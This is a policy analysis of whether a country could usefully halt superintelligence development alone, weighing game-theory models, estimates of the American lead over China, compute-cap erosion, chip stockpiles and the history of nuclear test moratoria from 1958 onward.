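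Opponents of a halt often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. Each party to a treaty would then gain by cheating. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. A treaty is still useful in that case, to convince each side that the other has really stopped.

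If the rival is certain to stop, a country in the illustration still races when p is below 0.2, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. When p is above 0.2, the country prefers to stop too, which makes it an assurance game. If the rival is certain to build, the threshold is 1, so stopping alone is better only if catastrophe is certain or haste adds to the danger. Showing that the race is an assurance game therefore strengthens the case for a treaty but does little to support a lone halt.

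The same switch appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from the summer of 2026. It sets the value of nobody building at zero and compares the gain from winning with the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad and 50% if the two are equal. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, partly because a leader who expected superintelligence to defeat ageing would be gambling for a very long life. The author replied that government leaders do not reason that way, though company chiefs might.

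*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly an answer to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that building a superintelligence, unlike building nuclear weapons, is the same act as using it. Because the other side could not retaliate if a rival secretly built one that worked, Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The two writers may disagree less than they seem. The post's 10% threshold applies when each side is confident that the other has stopped, while Ash was thinking about a rival that cheats. In the illustration, the threshold is 0.53 when the rival has an even chance of building, which is close to Ash's figure.

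Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar dividing line in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and a coordination game when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, for example, it becomes a coordination game, and cooperation becomes possible, once c is above 1.8.

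In RAND's model, a country never gains by holding back alone. If its rival has accelerated, it already faces the full loss c, so accelerating too adds no further loss and improves its odds of coming first. This assumes that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things that future work could change. Their baseline is also a slower race rather than a halt, because the model assumes that someone succeeds. When they let the race run over many rounds, cooperation became easier if success was far off and cautious development brought large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, likewise found that counting cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

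*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than RAND and argues that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing at all. It argues that the fear of coming second erodes the value of waiting, so players deploy early as if the risk were not there, contrary to the usual view that a big enough disaster makes every player wait. The illustration gives the same result at q = 1, where the rival is sure to build, because harm that falls on everyone, whoever causes it, gives no one a reason to hold back once someone is sure to cause it. But that is an extreme assumption, and the thresholds drop quickly as q moves away from 1.

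*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable formal result for a lone halt. It is a preprint, and two of its authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, and the harm from that loss is a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally matched, hostile rivals who are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take, the result is a prisoner's dilemma or something like it when the multiple is below about 1.6, and a trust game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each side would pause even if the other raced.

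A lead changes these figures. If one country's lead is slightly larger than the speed its rival can gain by cutting safety, the leader prefers to pause alone once loss of control is about 1.35 times as bad as winning is good. The follower would join only once it is about 3.6 times as bad. Between these two thresholds, the paper predicts "subversion", in which a cautious leader pauses and the follower races past its precautions. Both countries would find it easier to pause if they doubted that superintelligence was possible or if the winner's prize were smaller.

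These thresholds are too low for a real halt, because a country that pauses in this model can still win the race, though more slowly. Against a racing rival, a country that pauses wins about 18% of the time if the two are equally matched and about 62% of the time if it has the lead. Much of the leader's apparent willingness to stop is confidence that it can be careful and still win. Under a ban on training, it could not win until the ban ended.

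### The arguments for and against acting alone

MIRI argues that a halt "must extend to all countries". Scher and colleagues reason that if only the cautious stop, the rest will carry on. They think even an agreement between the United States and China would fail without enforcement elsewhere, because the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Each participant who reasons this way makes that belief more accurate for the others, which is why MIRI describes the race as a problem that only coordination can solve. MIRI expects a coalition led by the United States and China to attract or restrain nearly everyone else.

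Many supporters of a halt agree that one country should not stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks an imaginary opponent who answers every proposal for a mutual, enforceable pause by explaining why a unilateral one would be suicidal. The joke fairly describes some debates, but it is less helpful in defending a phased plan, which can begin with one country halting alone.

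Restricting the chip supply is one way to lower q without persuading every government. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of a research group, proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. One Dutch firm, ASML, sells the most advanced chipmaking machines and depends on one German supplier for their mirrors. The researchers think a global pause of this kind could last a decade or more. It would still need the cooperation of the countries that control the supply chain, but there are fewer of those than countries that might want to train a model.

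The case for continuing development is strongest in Washington. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that President Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the warnings of AI executives as overblown or self-serving. He has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion shortly after thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban.

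In the terms of the illustration, this is a belief that p is low and q is high, and anyone who believes both should race. Some who hold this view also put R near zero. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, and that either side could break out of any agreement too easily. Yet cutting R from 0.3 to 0 at q = 0.5 raises the threshold only from 0.53 to 0.60. Whether the rival would build matters more than how bad it would be to lose, but Washington's argument is more about losing. Alibaba's large investment shows that the company intends to compete, but not what Beijing would do if American companies stopped.

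Two academic papers argue against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that usually justify an American race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both are true, it argues, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy at home. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, part of the high q that Washington fears is a response to American racing. These are good reasons not to race harder, but neither paper shows that a country should stop entirely while its rival continues.

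Some of the leaders in the race have described an assurance game, in which each would stop if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange. By late November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so a company's willingness to stop if others do may not last until there is a treaty to sign.

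### The case for going first

The best argument for halting first is that China's progress may depend on America's. The newsletter essay *America First* notes a tension between two claims that opponents of a pause sometimes make together, that China would overtake the United States if America slowed down and that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing American development might slow both countries without a treaty.

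ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate alone and keep its lead. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved and pick up ideas that leak out. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not erase it. Each further gain in ability takes several times as much computing, so losing a large share of it would set American companies back less than one might think, and China is short of chips.

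This is an argument for slowing down, and it weakens as the slowdown approaches a halt. Chinese companies would progress more slowly without American models to learn from, but a long enough American halt would still let them take the lead.

In a simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leading country can reduce the risk of global catastrophe by pausing alone, but only for a limited time. When two countries race at full speed, that risk is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29%, close to the 27% when both countries pause. If the leader pauses for longer, the follower overtakes it. The result assumes that the first country to reach superintelligence ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79% rather than 7%.

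Halting first might also change other governments' minds. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers a company rather than a country, and argues that a lone pause by the most careful developer would affect governments. It therefore rejects the common view that such a pause would simply hand the lead to someone worse. As an example, it cites the reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, after which the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. This shows that officials can respond quickly to a vivid event. But calling for an institute falls far short of a ban, and Germany has little of the world's most advanced AI development to stop. The example also gives no evidence of how Beijing would react, which would matter most.

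Critics reply that a lone pause can leave the world less safe than no pause. It may shift development towards less scrupulous companies and governments, or come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that the time gained might be wasted. It argues that before GPT-3 was released in 2020, researchers had no capable AI to study, and years of theory on how to control it produced little of use. In the illustration, a pause whose time was wasted would delay the gamble without lowering p.

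That objection is strongest against a ban that also takes away the models researchers study. Under a halt that leaves existing AI in use, researchers could keep running experiments on systems far more capable than anything available in 2020. They could not study systems more capable than today's, so the objection still holds for any dangers that appear only in those systems.

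## How quickly a lone halt loses its effect

A lone halt by the leading country weakens as rivals catch up and as better training methods let developers achieve more under a fixed cap on computing. If the United States halted alone, rivals would probably catch up before better methods weakened the cap, because the American lead is less than a year by most estimates.

### How large the American lead is

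The earlier estimates by Scher and colleagues are of how long others would take to reach today's frontier, about six months if only the US pauses and a couple of years if the US and China pause without enforcement elsewhere. It is unclear how far beyond that frontier superintelligence lies.

Estimates made in 2026 put the American lead at slightly more than six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China is about seven months behind. The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the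 frontier.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offer another rough guide because many of the best are Chinese. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Four months may be too low, since Epoch compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

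The UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open model of June 2026 trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for that model's successor in October.

The most recent reports differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which the best Chinese model scored only 3% below its American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. But scores don't measure the lead in months, and only three of the top 15 models in that ranking were Chinese. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap, then three to six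 months, could grow to about nine. A working estimate of six to nine months seems reasonable. It is based mostly on released models, so the real lead could be larger if American companies are holding back stronger ones.

### The catch-up rule

If the leader halts alone with a lead of L months of frontier progress, and its rival moves at r times the frontier's pre-halt pace, the rival catches up after L/r months. A seven-month lead lasts seven months if the rival moves at full pace and 14 if it moves at half pace.

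| Lead when the halt begins | Full pace (r = 1) | Half pace (r = 0.5) | Quarter pace (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 24 months (the United States and China halt together) | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

A rival that catches up with the halted leader still has to build superintelligence. If superintelligence is D months of progress beyond today's frontier, the rival reaches it after (L + D)/r months. With a lead of seven months and, purely for illustration, a D of 36, superintelligence arrives in 36 months if nobody halts. If the leader halts and the rival continues at full pace, superintelligence arrives in 43 months, a delay equal to the lead. If the rival continues at half pace, it arrives in 86 months, a delay of more than four years. In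 this example, whether the rival slows down matters much more than how far behind it started. In the earlier payoff model, a lower r means a lower q, the chance that the rival builds superintelligence during the halt.

The half-pace case would still be hard for the country that stopped. It would lose its lead after 14 months and then spend six years behind, and the delay would be its only gain.

### Whether rivals would slow down without a frontier to follow

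Chinese companies stay close to the frontier partly by copying American methods and by training on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), copying mainly helps a company catch up, and it could pass the frontier only by inventing better methods. Chinese companies have needed these shortcuts, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing a company needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

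Once one company shows that something works, others know the effort is worth making, and they can copy it quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies released their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

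A halt in the leading country would end the supply of new examples of this kind, so r should fall, though it might not fall immediately. Existing models stay in use under a halt, and a rival could keep training on their outputs until it matched them. Losing a frontier to imitate would then slow the rival mostly after it had caught up. In the example above, a rival that covered the first seven months at full pace and the remaining 36 at half pace would still erase the lead in seven months, but it would need 79 months in total, almost as long as one that moved at half pace throughout.

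There are also reasons to doubt that r would fall much. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in the success of Kimi K3, a strong open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and credits good work on data, algorithms and architecture. If so, Chinese developers depend on American models less than many in Washington assume. A ban on researchers' work at home would also give them a reason to move abroad. In a post on countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI warns that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who relocate could make a large difference to a foreign project.

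A rival that caught up could even advance faster than the frontier did before the halt. Companies with plenty of computing power can use their best models to speed up their own research, and by then the rival would have models good enough to do the same. Epoch AI says this effect is noticeable at most today but expects it to grow within a few years. Chip supply would still limit the rival's progress. Epoch doubts that the gap between the United States and China will narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but it is much less certain about the longer term.

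The country that halts can influence r through its control of chips and models. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips made by Huawei. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. A halt would put more pressure on such controls, because American companies that had stopped training would need fewer chips, and chipmakers and data centre owners would look for customers elsewhere.

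### How a compute cap wears out

A fixed cap on training runs gets weaker every year as data and algorithms improve, even if no rival exists. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows what would have taken C × 3^t FLOP with the methods available at the start. After three years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

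The comparison with GPT-4 understates the problem because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and methods have improved since then. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth as much computing as the original GPT-4 but scores 142 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-4's 126. Three years into the cap, a model trained within it would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods available when the cap began, and so would be far better than GPT-4.

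The threefold rate is an average and could be too low. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index after a training run that Epoch speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one-eleventh of the compute. Distillation may explain part of the difference, and one pair of models can't establish a rate. The table therefore uses both the threefold rate and an assumed sixfold rate to show how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts before a permitted run matches the run that produced each model.

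| Run to match, with Epoch AI's estimate of its size | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 33 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 46 months | 28 months |
| Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 68 months | 42 months |

An invention as important as the transformer, which reduced the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, would shorten the 33 months in the table to about 12 if it arrived on the first day of the cap. A cap on training also doesn't limit the computing a model uses to answer questions, and since o1, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer.

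If regulators lowered the cap every year to compensate, they would soon have to inspect very small groups of chips. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To give the same protection at a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Regulators would then be inspecting ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

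If the United States halted alone, its rival would probably catch up before the cap lost its effect. At the paces in the earlier table, a seven-month lead would disappear in seven months to a little over two years, whereas at the threefold rate the cap would take nearly three years to allow the equivalent of even GPT-4's training run. If the United States and China halted together, the next developer would need two to four years to catch up, depending on whether it worked at full or half pace. Over that period, the erosion of the cap would matter about as much as the competition.

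### What research restrictions change

Restrictions on research slow the growth in efficiency. If they halved the pace of improvement, the yearly gain would fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold. After three years, a training run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to one that used 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap began, and after five and a half years it would be equivalent to GPT-4's. If the restrictions stopped progress, the cap would keep its effect for as long as they lasted.

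A country that halts alone can restrict only its own researchers. Its companies could still read foreign papers and take apart foreign open models, then use what they learned in training runs below the cap. As a partial remedy, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. In a lone halt, these checks would make the domestic cap much more effective but leave domestic companies further behind their foreign competitors.

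Enforcing the ban would be difficult even at home. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues expect it to help somewhat that few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

### Companies that lose customers to rivals

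MIRI predicts in its post that less cautious companies outside an agreement will undercut companies inside it, and that the disadvantaged companies will lobby their governments against joining. These companies would have the same reason to lobby for repealing a halt already in force.

Companies under a lone halt might not push for repeal immediately. According to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, and most of their spending on computing goes to experiments. A company that had to stop developing new models could cut much of that spending and keep selling the models it had. This might improve its finances for a few months, although investors who had paid for growth would still object. The company would want repeal more as competitors' products caught up with its own.

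That could happen before the rival caught up, because many customers will accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The Business Times reports that cheaper Chinese models are also closing the gap in user numbers. But the Chinese industry is in a price war and may remain unprofitable until 2030, so its companies may not be able to keep prices this low throughout a long halt.

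A government could protect the home market by banning imports of AI services, which MIRI recommends for members of its agreement. The ban would not protect American companies' sales abroad, and domestic businesses that wanted the better foreign product would join those favouring repeal.

### Chips that pile up during the halt

If a country stops large training runs but keeps buying chips, it builds up the capacity for a much larger run later. During the halt, the chips can run existing models for customers, and when it ends, they can switch to training.

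Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and training efficiency triples. After three years, the country has eight times as many chips and each can do 27 times as much training, so a developer using the same share of the stock as before could do a training run with 216 times the effective compute of its last one. If research restrictions halve the pace of efficiency improvement, the factor is about 42. These growth rates are assumptions, but they illustrate how, after a halt that covers only training, developers could skip many intermediate systems that researchers would otherwise have had time to study.

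Developers would also have an incentive to prepare. Finke notes that if they are confident a time limit will not be renewed, they can use the time before it expires to get ready for a larger effort, and the limits might have to cover those preparations too. He envisions raising the cap in small steps. This would spread out the leap, provided developers still obeyed the cap after the first increase.

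The chip stockpile also protects the country that halted alone, because if the rival caught up, the country could resume quickly with more chips than the rival had. That protection might make a government more willing to halt alone, but using the stockpile would restart the race at a higher speed. Having it would also make others less likely to believe the country's promise to stay halted.

A ban on new chips or the removal of old ones would reduce the danger. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not replace them would lose capacity over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on monitoring instead.

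### What a country could do with the time

A few months is probably too little time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which is the main purpose of a halt. In his talk, Scher criticised plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then use their lead for safety work, because such plans leave only "a couple months" to solve every problem. A lone halt with a six-month lead has much the same problem. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short. For a seven-month lead to last five years, the rival would have to advance at about 12% of the frontier's former pace.

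The time would be better spent on tasks that officials already know how to do and that could make the halt last longer. A government could require owners of AI chips to register them. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, because one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home and companies often announce where they are building. Scher is less confident about finding smaller sites. Engineers could also test ways of checking what chips are being used for. Any treaty would need such checks, and research on them is still at an early stage.

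Officials could use the same months to tighten controls on chip rental and distillation, which would lower r, and to show the rival that the halt is real. If the rival then agreed to stop as well, both countries would face the longer catch-up time in the last row of the first table. If the rival refused, the government would know within about a year whether the rival had slowed, though by then the government's own country might already have lost its lead.

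## How long restraint has lasted when no treaty held it in place

No country has halted AI development, so evidence about how long governments keep a halt while they wait for a treaty has to come from weapons. Since 1958, governments have several times stopped testing or building weapons without a treaty in force requiring it. Some of these halts ended within three years, and others have lasted about three decades.

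### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air for most of the 1950s. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and public fear of fallout grew with them. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed by the autumn, after about half a year. All three held last-minute tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

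The joint moratorium that followed was conditional on reciprocity from the start. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the suspension a year at a time, provided that an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. The Soviet Union broke the condition within days by testing after the talks opened, as Eisenhower (1958) announced on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. His terms left him free to resume American tests, but he did not, and the Soviet tests soon stopped.

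The year ended without an agreement. The United States and Britain extended their suspension to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. Time pointed out that Washington then had to choose between leaving the suspension in place and testing first, which would be a propaganda loss. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) let the American pledge lapse on 31 December. He said the country was free to test but would announce any test in advance, and that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The moratorium lasted another 20 months on that basis.

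Verification was the main obstacle in Geneva. In 1958 a conference of experts from both sides concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. American scientists then produced data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, according to Burr and Montford, but critics of the moratorium used such doubts to argue that the Soviet Union could cheat. Negotiators still came close to a partial ban in spring 1960, but relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

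Military and laboratory officials on both sides wanted to resume testing, and the Soviet Union did so first, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and testing on 1 September. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), written within a week, estimated that the Soviet military had a growing technical need for tests, most urgently for missile defences, and that the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August that seemed unlikely, so they had to decide whether to resume first themselves.

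The stated Soviet condition had little to do with the decision. In May, Moscow had threatened to resume testing if France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, continued. According to a 1961 chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, an American diplomat pointed out in Geneva that France had not tested since that threat. Soviet preparations had also begun well before the announcement. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American diplomatic records, the official Herbert Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics since the spring and had pursued weapon design vigorously since 1958.

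On 5 September 1961, Kennedy responded to Soviet nuclear tests by ordering American underground tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The first American explosion followed ten days later. By 17 September the Soviet Union had carried out 11 tests and the United States two, according to a 1961 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In January 1963, while treaty talks continued, Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada but said that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

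### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 without waiting for the United States. Of these cases, his moratorium is the closest to a unilateral halt on AI. He set it to expire at the end of the year but promised to continue it indefinitely if the United States joined. President Reagan's administration refused. According to *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), administration spokesmen argued that the Soviet Union had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test warheads for its MX and Trident II missiles. They also argued that nobody could verify a moratorium.

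The accusation about timing may have had some merit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* cited a British newsletter's report that NATO believed Moscow had already finished the tests it needed for two new missiles. If so, the Soviet Union gave up little in the first months of the halt.

The argument about verification was weaker. Von Hippel, an American physicist who advised Gorbachev's circle, recounts that in 1979 a network of seismic stations in Norway detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the main Soviet test site, about 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake in the Pacific. In the summer of 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations at the test site. Many Politburo members disliked the idea, but when Gorbachev wondered whether to allow it, his adviser Evgeny Velikhov told him the Americans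 had already arrived.

Gorbachev kept renewing the moratorium although the United States kept testing. In January 1986 he extended it to 31 March, and then until the next American test. After that test, in April, Moscow declared the moratorium over (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Rap U.S., Cancel Moratorium*). But the Soviet Union did not test, and Gorbachev extended the halt again on 14 May, in his television address on the Chernobyl disaster, and in August, to 1 January 1987.

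Opposition grew within the Soviet Union. A US government analysis of Soviet media, held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file, noted that Gorbachev had used two rare television addresses to reassure citizens about security. General Nikolay Chervov, who spoke for the armed forces on arms control, said the political benefits outweighed the damage, but that a country that stops testing while another continues falls "significantly behind". The commentator Aleksandr Bovin said on television that he was not very sure "our military comrades" were happy.

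By December the Soviet leadership wanted to end the moratorium. A secret memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that abstaining further might harm Soviet security. It proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987 and keeping to roughly the earlier rate of testing, so that the Soviet Union would retain the goodwill it had won. The Soviet Union would also offer to stop again whenever the United States did. An accompanying draft resolution gave officials one week to submit a testing programme for 1987, so resuming evidently posed little technical difficulty.

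The United States conducted a nuclear test in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the same month after about 18 months of restraint. By September, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

The halt changed some minds in the United States. The House of Representatives called for a one-year mutual moratorium if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, and von Hippel credits the seismic stations with making verification seem much less of an obstacle. But the Reagan administration did not want to stop testing, and its spokesmen said a moratorium was not in America's security interests. The United States did not stop until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The episode fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, which predict that a visible halt persuades only a rival that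 already thinks the danger is serious.

### Three decades of waiting for the test-ban treaty

The last Soviet test took place in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. Congress then passed a testing moratorium that President George H. W. Bush chose not to veto, and China stopped testing in 1996. That year governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions but enters into force only after 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reported that 179 states had ratified it but that it was still not in force. The United States, China and Iran have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Ukrainian outlet iPress.ua.

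Governments have nevertheless behaved almost as if the treaty were binding. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than ten since, according to Kommersant. North Korea conducted six of these, and India and Pakistan conducted the others in 1998.

The countries with the largest arsenals were in a position to stop nuclear testing. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests and replaced testing with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, according to TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*. The 1992 law allowed up to 15 more tests if needed to keep weapons safe or reliable. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary met the heads of the weapons laboratories and concluded that none was necessary.

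This restraint is now less secure than at any time since the 1990s. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary then said Trump did not mean underground nuclear explosions.

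Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, revived the doubt early in 2026. According to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*, he insisted that Trump had been serious and that the United States would base its standard on what Russia and China were doing. He accused China of a secret underground test on 22 June 2020 equivalent to ten tonnes of explosive, a fiftieth of the size of the explosion the Norwegian stations detected in 1979. Russia and China deny testing in secret. Russia has promised to match any American test, and according to RT, its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November 2026 that it would respond.

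Every government in this dispute says it will hold back as long as the others do. But if Washington acted on a mistaken suspicion about the 2020 explosion, the moratoria could end even though China had never cheated. If the suspicion is correct, the moratoria have been weaker than they looked for years.

### Fissile material and intermediate-range missiles

Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments have been trying since the 1990s to negotiate a ban on producing more of either for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but it works by consensus and has never started substantive negotiations. Pakistan has been the main opponent in recent years because it wants a treaty to cover existing stocks, in which it believes India has an advantage.

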